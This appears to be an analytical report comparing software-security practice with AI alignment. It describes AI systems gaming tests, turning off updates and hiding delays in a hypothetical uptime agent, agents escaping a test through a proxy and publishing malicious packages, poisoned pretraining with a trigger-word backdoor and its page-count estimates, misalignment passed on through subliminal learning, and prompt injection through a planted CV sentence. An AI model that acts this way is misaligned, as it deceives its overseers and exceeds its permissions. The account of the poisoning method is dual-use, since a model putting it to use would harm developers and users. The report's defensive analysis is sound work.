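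The attacker still has to get those documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines one way to do it, which is to post the text in the comment sections of websites. It estimates that an attempt on any one page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. The number of pages to target is then:

Pages = documents needed / chance of inclusion = 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

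To allow for a lower chance of inclusion, the study gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which it describes as feasible with automated commenting.

Souly and colleagues' backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance, and they didn't test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a more dangerous backdoor through that later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the early training text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. It presented downloading and running the attacker's script as the normal step when a file path contained the word "anthropic".

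The largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. They also did as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so a customer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect anything.

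The 0.1% amounted to about 100 million tokens, far more text than 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues still had some success with 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. All of these models are small by commercial standards, so nobody has shown that the attack works on a frontier model. However, larger models were more susceptible in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so there is little reason so far to think that a frontier model's size protects it.

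A bill of materials helps with data poisoning only after someone finds the poisoned pages, when provenance records can show which models trained on them. A matching hash confirms that the developer trained on the same file that the dataset's publisher released. If the attacker posted the poison before the publisher collected the web pages, the hash will match even though the file is poisoned.

### A model made entirely of genuine parts

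Poisoning involves an attacker. Suppose instead that, without an attacker, a company building a coding agent follows every recommended practice. It downloads an open base model and verifies the signature. It licenses a set of programming tasks, checks the hash, and has its own staff write and sign the training code.

During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward whenever a testing program reports that all tests have passed. The testing program has the same early-exit loophole as in Anthropic's experiment, and training strengthens the habit of using it. The company then signs the finished weights and issues an AI bill of materials, in which every entry is accurate:

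| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Base model | Name and version of the open model, with a matching hash |
| Datasets | Licensed programming tasks, with source and hash |
| Training | Reinforcement learning, with the name of the algorithm |
| Weights | Hash of the finished file |
| Known limitations | Nothing about tests, because nobody has noticed the habit |

If a model games its tests, a customer who checks every line of its bill of materials will still find nothing wrong. The signature will also be valid, because it only verifies that the customer received the model the developer signed.

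A customer whose SBOM doesn't list a flawed library can reasonably stop worrying about that library. But if an AI system's bill of materials lists no bad dispositions, the customer learns only that nobody recorded any.

Listing the testing program in a fuller bill of materials would be useful later, and a defender of the software view could fairly say that it belongs there as a component with a bug. But listing a program doesn't reveal its loopholes, and some bad rewards involve no bug, as with the uptime agent, whose reward came from a counter that counted uptime correctly.

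### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train models on text that other models have written. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that this can pass on traits that have no visible connection to the text. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, then trained a student, which started from the same original model, on the remaining sequences. The student then named owls far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. When the teacher was misaligned, the student became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

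This seems to happen because the teacher and student start from the same base model. The teacher's trait is a small shift in its weights, which slightly affects everything it writes, including numbers. Training the student to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires some of the trait. The researchers proved a version of this for a single small training step. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a general message about owls that any model could pick up.

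An AI bill of materials that followed the G7 list would let an investigator see the link between the two models, because the lineage entry should name the teacher and the dataset entry should explain how the numbers were generated. It would not record the trait unless someone had already noticed it in one of the models, and anyone who opened the dataset would find only numbers.

Recording which teacher model wrote the student's data is still worthwhile, because knowing this is much more informative than reading the data. If someone later discovers that the teacher is misaligned, they can use the records to see that the student might be too, and the base-model entry helps them judge how seriously to take that possibility.

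### What provenance could contribute to alignment

Records could help with the test-gaming model in the same way. Suppose the company discovers the loophole in its testing program six months later. If it kept a record of the rewards, training environments and parent models for every training run, an engineer could search for the flawed version of the program and find, say, three models trained with it. The search might also find a fourth that wasn't trained with the program but was trained on output from one of the three. Without the records, the company would have to test every model for a habit that may appear only in certain situations.

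Investigators could also work backwards from a disposition to its cause. If two models rewrite tests and a third doesn't, comparing their training records would narrow the possible causes. Saved copies from different points in training would help show when the habit began. OpenAI could connect GPT-4o's flattery with the new thumbs-up reward because it knew what it had changed. Another company that had trained a model on that version's output would need a lineage record to know to check for flattery too.

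The training entry in the G7 elements covers the type of learning and the algorithm, but no entry yet covers what earned a reward. Adding one would require little change to the format but a large change from developers, who have commercial reasons to keep their rewards secret. They could keep the detailed records private and publish only the hashes, so that an investigator could later confirm that nobody had rewritten them. CISA's 2026 guidance would help a little because it requires an SBOM's author to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, so customers could at least tell whether a developer was withholding its reward information or hadn't kept track of it.

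Such records only show which models might be affected. Two models trained on the same reward can turn out differently, so someone still has to test each one. The reward may also come from another model, whose scores are hard to explain. And the search can't begin until somebody notices either the loophole or the behaviour.

### Whether agent incidents are supply-chain incidents

Some people in the security industry give the supply chain a much larger role. Mario Vuksan's *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), an opinion piece for the news site CyberScoop, argues that nearly all of the year's AI agent incidents "ran through the software supply chain". Vuksan works with the security company ReversingLabs, which checks software packages and model files for malicious content, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

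In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that fetches software packages for other machines. One of Anthropic's models published malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers said OpenAI's agents made more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, the Ruby registry. RubyGems removed over 500 of the packages as malicious, although OpenAI maintains that the agents' tasks were benign.

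Even so, "nearly all" looks too strong on his own evidence. He reports four incidents at Anthropic but describes packages in only one, and he traces the first three to a configuration error that left internet access on. He also mentions an OpenAI agent that read non-public files on an Australian government portal, but doesn't connect this to any package. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, described earlier, needed only a permission that somebody had given it.

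The claim also stretches the term "supply-chain attack". In an ordinary supply-chain attack, the victim installs something bad from a supplier. This happened in PromptMink, a campaign that ReversingLabs ties to a North Korean group. The attackers wrote documentation designed to persuade AI coding assistants to use their packages, and one assistant added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency project. But in July, OpenAI's agents used the proxy as a way out, and nobody had supplied them with a bad package. In the PyPI case, the AI agent was the supplier. According to a summary of Anthropic's report by StepSecurity, another security company, 15 systems installed the package within about an hour, including a malware scanner that ran the code to analyse it.

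The route an agent took and its reason for taking it need separate explanations. In PromptMink, the malicious packages supplied both, because their documentation persuaded the assistant to install them, so blocking the packages would have dealt with the whole problem. In the July incident, the proxy supplied only the route. Vuksan writes that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, which no inventory of the proxy's components would have shown. An SBOM wouldn't have warned anyone about the route either, because the proxy's flaw was not yet on any list of known vulnerabilities.

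Vuksan recognises much of this. He distinguishes agents that misuse their access from agents that attackers steer, and writes that "prompts and training shape what an agent attempts", while infrastructure determines what it can do. His advice to inspect every package and model file before an agent uses it is sound, and following it carefully could have protected some of the 15 systems that installed the PyPI package. Inspection would do less to stop agents determined to find a test's answers. If OpenAI had repaired the proxy in June, those agents might well have looked for another way out.

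## Memory safety, and removing a whole class of flaws by design

Fixing one proxy leaves every other flaw in place, but software engineers can sometimes build programs so that a whole class of flaws can't occur. Memory safety is the best-measured example, and CISA has campaigned for it.

### Reading past the end of a buffer

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for some data. Suppose a chat server stores the word "hello" in a five-character buffer, and a user can request a copy by stating how many characters to send back. The user asks for 500. If the server is written in C, an older language that still underlies much basic software, and the programmer forgot to check the requested length against the buffer's size, the server sends "hello" followed by the next 495 characters in memory, which could include someone else's password.

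One line of code fixes this, but a large C program copies memory in thousands of places, and the programmer has to get every one right.

Rust, a newer language that gives similar control over the hardware, leaves much of this job to the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Rust stores each buffer's length with the buffer, and the compiler adds a check to any read that it can't prove will stay inside. The request for 500 characters then fails without leaking anything. The compiler catches other memory errors before the program runs. For example, it won't translate a program in which one part might use a piece of memory after another part has released it.

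The compiler is designed to reject programs it can't verify, even if they are harmless, and the programmer has to rewrite them in a form it can check. Where this is impractical, such as in code that controls hardware directly, programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety themselves.

### What happened at Android

Google (2024) reports that its Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), so the share didn't fall just because other flaws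 became more common.

Google did this while leaving most of the old code alone. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most of the remaining ones are in new or recently changed code. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Switching to a memory-safe language for new code therefore prevented most new memory-safety flaws.

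Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability. It was in unsafe Rust, and Google caught it before release. The rate is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for Android's older C and C++ code. The comparison slightly favors Rust, since researchers have had less time to search the newer code. But even with a hundred more undiscovered flaws, the Rust code would still have about 50 times fewer per line than the C and C++ code.

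Google also worked on making its existing C and C++ code safer during these years, so the improvement isn't all due to Rust. The switch doesn't seem to have slowed developers down. Android's programmers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code.

CISA has urged other software makers to follow by publishing memory-safe roadmaps, which are plans for moving their products to memory-safe languages. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's estimate that memory-safety errors cause two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in software that uses memory-unsafe languages. In June 2024 CISA and the FBI reported that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages.

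The cost of rewriting old code has been a major obstacle, but that cost may be falling. In a June 2026 opinion piece for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, security specialist Kathleen Moriarty argued that AI increasingly lets companies move an entire codebase to a safer language quickly. She added that hardware flaws and malicious code from insiders would remain.

Lai and Spring sensibly ask for memory-safe programs to open model files. A model file typically states how many numbers each part of the model contains, and a loading program that uses a false count without checking it can make the same error as the chat server. A memory-safe loader prevents that error, but it doesn't protect against misalignment, because it would load the uptime agent's weights correctly too.

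### Why the method works

Memory safety has an exact definition, which a compiler can enforce without human judgement. The definition is the same for a payroll system and a video game, so enforcing it doesn't require specifying what a program is for.

This also makes the guarantee narrow. The online shop from the first section could rewrite its whole site in Rust and still show customers each other's invoices, because the compiler has no information about who should see an invoice.

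Misalignment is usually more like the invoice problem than the buffer problem. Turning off updates is misbehaviour on most servers, but an administrator may want it on a machine used to test old software. A checker given only the command couldn't distinguish the two cases. Prompt injection looks like a better candidate for removal by design, because the rule "don't take orders from strangers" hardly depends on the task.

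### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

Programmers already have a reliable fix for SQL injection, the database attack in NVIDIA's comparison. With a parameterised query, a website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns security professionals not to assume that prompt injection will become rare in the same way. A language model has nothing like a parameterised query, because it predicts the next token without separating the developer's instructions from a stranger's text.

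His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. Developers can train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, or mark the CV as data. Both measures make the attack harder without guaranteeing that the model will ignore the hidden sentence. Blocking known phrases is less effective than either, because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence.

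David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection inside the model. He calls models "inherently confusable", a reference to the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with more privileges than they have into acting for them. He recommends putting safeguards in ordinary code outside the model, where they behave predictably.

### Enforcing the separation outside the model

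Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and tests it in systems with several agents.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised, and send the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. If an attacker has planted "forward this to our competitor" in the notes, the second model may write a bad summary, but it can't send anything, and the planning model never receives the planted sentence. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and can check them against security rules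 before each action.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that text from outside can't add an action to the agent's plan. That text can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes, for instance if the program adds a calendar entry whenever the notes mention a deadline. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes several designs with the same aim and contrasts them with training a model to resist injections or trying to detect them, which can reduce the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee anything.

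Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on two sets of tasks, one for attacks and one for ordinary work. Their extension of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, also controls what agents pass to each other.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Average loss of task success | Loss for the two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
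| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | about 25 points | about 14 points |

The remaining 0.2% came from the way agents pass requests to each other. In a demonstration of the same weakness, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that queried the database and the agent in charge both followed their plans, but the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does.

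The drawbacks are considerable, partly because the planning model has to write its program before the data is read. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL brought it those drawbacks with no added security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might well have succeeded against the model without CaMeL. A guarantee is most valuable against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a benchmark can't include.

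CaMeL shows that a security property of ordinary programs can also hold for AI agents if ordinary code enforces it. It helps much less with misalignment, because its design assumes the planning model can be trusted. If an administrator asks for maximum uptime and the planning model writes a program that turns off updates, no outside text has influenced the plan, and the interpreter will run the program. A security rule could forbid the command, but only if someone had thought to write that rule beforehand.

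### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious approach is to prove that an AI system's actions are acceptable. Engineers have proved mathematically that some ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, meets a formal description of what it should do. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4 as a success but notes that such proofs are difficult to extend to AI, because a proof about ordinary software assumes a fixed and known machine, whereas an AI system may act in surroundings that its designers only partly understand.

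*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including the AI's surroundings in the proof. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

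For an agent that manages servers, the world model would describe what each command does to a machine. The specification might require every server to install security updates within seven days. Whenever the agent proposed a plan, the verifier would look for a proof that the plan meets this requirement, and the agent could act only if the verifier found one. Nobody would need to understand the agent's weights, because the verifier would check the plan.

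The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the chance of making no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. One suggested remedy is to let the system run for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period.

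Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good enough models of the world must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complex, dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well. This only partly answers the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model. The AI's predictions may take a form that no verifier can use. A safety proof also has to cover everything that could go wrong with a plan, whereas an agent needs only one plan that works. To address the first problem, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that can be formally analysed, but this is still largely a research programme.

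### The specification is the hard part

Even if the verifier and the world model both work perfectly, the specification can leave shortcuts open, as a more careful order did for the uptime agent. The agent could install every update on time and never reboot, or delete the most troublesome servers from the inventory so that the rule no longer applies to them.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification that works well in ordinary use may fail once a capable system searches for plans that satisfy it. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

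"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Memory safety would probably belong at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. A specification that ruled out misalignment in general would have to be close to level 7, and nobody knows how to write one.

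*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI systems that control robots and other machines, adds that even a correct specification can fail in practice. A verified program may still act unsafely if a sensor gives it wrong information or an action has an unexpected effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise what a system should do. A training reward does this too, usually badly. They are right, and a written specification has the advantage that regulators and other outsiders can read it and object. But a proof that a system meets its specification makes people more confident, which is dangerous if the specification has a gap.

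They also expect AI to help write and criticise specifications, but the evidence so far is thin. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2025 case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether they had the right meaning. Today's AI models are stronger, though someone still has to judge whether a formula matches what people meant.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that narrow guarantees are useful by themselves. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision and try to prove that the car as a whole avoids one. The researchers suggest starting with easier targets, such as DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also propose using AI to translate C programs into Rust, with a proof that the new program does the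 same thing as the old one. These projects would limit the damage a misaligned system could do, but they wouldn't make it less misaligned.

### Whether verification is impossible

Some researchers argue that verification would face problems even with a perfect specification. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe.

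One of these programs checks the even numbers from four upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe there is no such number (Goldbach's conjecture), but they have never proved it. The program is therefore safe if the conjecture is true, and a gatekeeper that could certify the program would have settled a famous open problem. Watching the program run doesn't help, because it could run for a million steps without opening the safe and still open it on the next.

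Pérez-Acle proves that no method of checking finite evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, since anyone who watches one for long enough will eventually see it do something unsafe. A time limit makes every case decidable, but for some programs a checker can do little better than run them for the whole period.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier of a fully general AI can be always right, able to certify every safe system, and reasonably fast all at once. He adds that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. Melo and colleagues (2025) had proposed avoiding such results by building only AI systems that are finite and certain to halt, which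 a verifier could in principle check exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this works for one fixed system, but not for every system it might turn itself into.

These results, like Rice's theorem, rule out a perfect verifier, but memory safety doesn't require one. No algorithm can decide for every C program whether it will ever read past the end of a buffer, but Rust avoids the problem by rejecting some harmless programs. A gatekeeper could likewise reject the Goldbach program without deciding whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle reaches a similar position, that a gatekeeper can't judge every program but can aim for a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Self-modification is harder, but a developer could require each new version to pass the verifier before it runs and accept that many harmless versions will fail.

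*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), despite its title, also accepts that such limits don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The impossibility results are therefore a weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI than the difficulty of writing the specification. A cautious verifier can reject programs it can't analyse, but it can't make up for a specification that leaves out what people wanted.

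A cautious checker is also harder to satisfy with a trained model than with ordinary code. A programmer whose code fails Rust's checks can usually rewrite it in an hour, but if a verifier rejected a set of weights, nobody would know how to change them to pass. This is a good reason to verify an agent's plans instead.

### Removing causes in training

Google describes three older ways of dealing with memory errors: patching them after discovery, making them harder to exploit, and searching for them with automated tools. All three helped, but each left developers with continuing work because new errors kept appearing. Retraining a model whenever someone reports bad behaviour has the same weakness. Developers can't yet prevent misalignment the way Rust prevents memory errors, but they can remove some causes of misalignment before training starts.

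Exploitable rewards are the clearest candidate, since learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead a model to misbehave more widely. A developer could run the model's code in one process and calculate the grade in another, so that the code can affect its grade only through the answers it returns. This would be better than patching the early-exit trick and then each new trick in turn. Like memory safety, this rule is exact and enforceable with ordinary software, and it applies to any programming task. As at Android, a developer could start by requiring it for every new training environment.

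*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives some reason to prefer this to changing what a model learns about cheating. The researchers gave a model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting early or memorising the expected answers. They tried to prevent wider misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such cheating as compatible with being aligned, but this didn't work. For comparison, they produced models that didn't cheat by training them in a version of the environment with every loophole closed.

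Separating the grader from the code wouldn't stop a model from memorising the expected answers, because the model would still be returning answers. Hidden tests with fresh inputs would prevent most of this. Neither measure would help with the uptime agent, whose reward involved no bug. Its developer would again have to patch the reward one shortcut at a time.

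## Limiting what an AI agent can reach and do

An organisation that can't change an agent's goal can still decide which machines, files and commands the agent may use. Banks restrict their staff in a similar way. Requiring a second signature for large payouts limits the loss whether the teller is a thief, has fallen for a forged letter or has misread a figure. Security teams have many measures like this that don't require knowing why an account is being misused, so these measures are the part of the software view most likely to work on misalignment.

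Least privilege restricts an agent to the access its task needs. A separate identity gives the agent its own account, so administrators can tell its actions from those of staff and can cut it off without locking anyone else out. Segmentation divides a network so that trouble in one part doesn't easily spread. Logs record what the agent did. Human approval holds certain actions until a person agrees, and reversibility means someone can undo actions afterwards.

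### The uptime agent with broad rights, then narrow ones

Suppose a company tells its agent to maximise the uptime of 200 servers and, to save time, lets it use the administrators' shared account. The agent turns off security updates on all of them. The log records the change under "admin", a name that eight people also use, so a month later nobody can easily tell whether a person or the agent made it. With the same account, the agent could also delete log entries, silence alarms, remove unreliable servers from the inventory and grant further permissions.

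The company then gives the agent its own account, which works on only 20 servers in one segment. The agent can read the uptime figures and restart crashed programs, but it can't change update settings, edit logs or alter permissions. It can propose a reboot time, which an administrator has to approve. The company also keeps a copy of every server's settings.

As long as these limits hold, the agent can't turn off the updates, whatever its goal. If it tries, the log records the attempt under its name, which gives the company early evidence of a problem with the agent's behaviour.

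Some harm remains possible, because limiting what an agent can do doesn't make it do its job. Updates still need reboots, and the agent proposes the times. It could report every week that it has found no safe time. The servers would then fall behind on patches much as before, even though the updates stayed switched on and the agent broke no rule.

The agent could also keep restarting a program that crashes because of a failing disk, which would keep the uptime figure high until the disk failed completely. The company can't take away the permission to restart programs, because that is what the agent is for. The agent can also influence what the administrator does by giving advice. If it describes an update as risky and the administrator postpones it, the agent has delayed the update through the administrator's permissions.

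Saved settings offer limited protection because restoring them doesn't undo harm that has already happened. An administrator can turn updates back on in a minute, but if an attacker stole customer records while updates were off, nobody can reverse the theft.

Segmentation has a weakness specific to trained models. If the company runs ten copies of the agent, one for each segment, a bad disposition in the weights is present in all ten from the start, whereas an intruder would have to break into each segment separately. The same problem arises when copies of an agent check each other's work. If three checkers each miss a bad plan 10% of the time, independently, all three miss it in only 0.1% of cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, the rate could stay close to 10%.

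The narrow rights are still far better, because an agent with broad rights could expose every server and erase the evidence. With narrow rights it can delay patches, but a separate system's weekly list of overdue updates would reveal the delay.

### What the joint guidance offers against each risk

The guidance that CISA, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners published in May 2026 relies heavily on such limits. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. A central system should check the agent's permissions at every request, because a permission that was reasonable at start-up may not be reasonable later. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and system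 designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

The agencies want organisations to use their existing security frameworks to manage goal misalignment, specification gaming and strategic deception too, but they concede that governance mechanisms made for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents.

NIST has made a similar choice with less attention to misalignment. Its preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) organises AI risks under its existing Cybersecurity Framework. The three focus areas are securing AI components, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. The uptime agent has no obvious place in these areas or in CISA's 2023 categories.

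The joint guidance lists risks and measures separately and mostly leaves readers to match them. For the risks that need no attacker, the closest matches are these:

| Behaviour risk | Measures that limit or reveal damage | Measures that address the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misalignment and specification gaming | Lists of forbidden actions, human approval for high-impact actions, rollback | Testing rewards for gaming, adding security constraints to performance goals, giving clear objectives with "do-not-do" rules |
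| Misread instructions | Stopping and asking a person when uncertain | Checking that the system has interpreted the intent correctly before it acts |
| Strategic deception | Comparing the agent's reports with independent logs, denying it write access to logs, examining its reasoning | Adversarial training, though not specifically against deception |
| Unexpected capabilities | Sandboxes, isolation, gradual increases in access | Training in simulations where the agent can learn the consequences of its actions |

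Most of the guidance belongs in the middle column. The best advice in the right-hand column is to test rewards for specification gaming and to include security constraints in them. If a developer had penalised missing patches during training, switching off updates would have been a poor way to earn reward. But many companies that build agents rent the underlying model and have no control over its training. They can write "do-not-do" rules, but these cover only the shortcuts somebody has thought of.

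The agencies also recommend monitoring for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline. This could catch an agent that has replaced its task with another. It would miss the uptime agent, whose written objective is still the one the organisation approved.

The measures against deception are more convincing. If the agent falsely reports that all updates are current, the update server's records will show otherwise, provided the agent can't edit them. However, catching one false report doesn't make the agent less likely to make another. The check also works only for statements that can be compared with some other record. A log can't settle whether there was a safe time for a reboot, for example, because that is partly a matter of judgement.

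The agencies don't claim to have solved these problems. They advise that, until methods mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is sensible for an organisation that can't tell whether its agent is aligned.

### AI agents as insiders

Security teams have long dealt with employees who do harm through their legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that the US government should treat AI models used in sensitive work as insiders.

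Official definitions of an insider threat don't require malice, so an agency can apply the idea to a model without deciding whether a model can intend anything. The National Insider Threat Task Force, for example, describes an insider who uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Pistillo and colleagues also quote a 2020 CISA guide that counts "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures" as a form of sabotage, which describes the uptime agent better than anything in CISA's AI roadmap. The joint guidance, by contrast, uses the term "insider threat" only for an agent that an attacker has compromised.

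Most existing programmes define an insider as a person, which Pistillo and colleagues see as a gap. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring missed something. An agency should also specify which behaviours disqualify a model from access, much as it does for people with security clearances.

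*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned AI agent to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals, passes every check and does valuable work until an unusual situation arises. The survey's conclusion that no test before deployment can detect such an agent holds only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. Real models are less consistent, and testers do catch some of them misbehaving.

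Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Employers rely partly on most employees wanting to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and it isn't clear that anything comparable restrains a model. A model may also be running in thousands of copies, unlike a dishonest employee. But an organisation can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times, record every command it issues and replace it overnight, none of which is possible with an employee.

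The comparison can also expose gaps in AI safety plans. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares insider-risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring, controls and resilience to detect or absorb harm. It doesn't cover an AI that helps a malicious person get into the company's systems, a possibility that is obvious to someone who investigates insiders.

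### The case that limits are enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and that people can decide how much power to give it. They therefore concentrate on keeping AI from acquiring that power, whereas people who fear superintelligence tend to concentrate on aligning it because they assume a capable enough system will acquire power anyway.

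Narayanan and Kapoor would limit AI agents with methods from existing fields. They would take least privilege and access controls from cybersecurity, and fail-safes and circuit breakers from safety engineering. A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a threshold. They would also use what interface designers know about making actions reversible. They place the main defence against misalignment "downstream" of the model, in hardened infrastructure and better security that would also protect against human attackers.

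They also expect organisations to notice bad goals early, because a system has to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would immediately shut it down.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. They call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Defenders can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep several layers of defence in case one fails.

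"AI as Normal Technology" classifies catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements could show which.

Much of this is persuasive. Limits on access work against thieves, mistakes and misaligned agents alike, so an organisation can adopt them without first settling the argument about misalignment. They also don't require anyone to write down everything people want, which was the main obstacle to proving an AI system safe.

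The argument about gradual trust is weaker, because it works best for failures that are easy to see. A robot that steals paperclips would cause a scandal on its first day. The uptime agent would do well in a trial, because uptime would rise at once, while the damage from missing patches might not appear for months. Its owner could then reasonably give it more servers. A model that recognises tests could also earn trust by behaving well during them.

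In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as an alternative to restricting which models companies can release. The essay is mainly about misuse, but the same downstream defences are supposed to protect against misalignment. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and that governments have done little about it, so they are partly arguing for defences that somebody still has to build.

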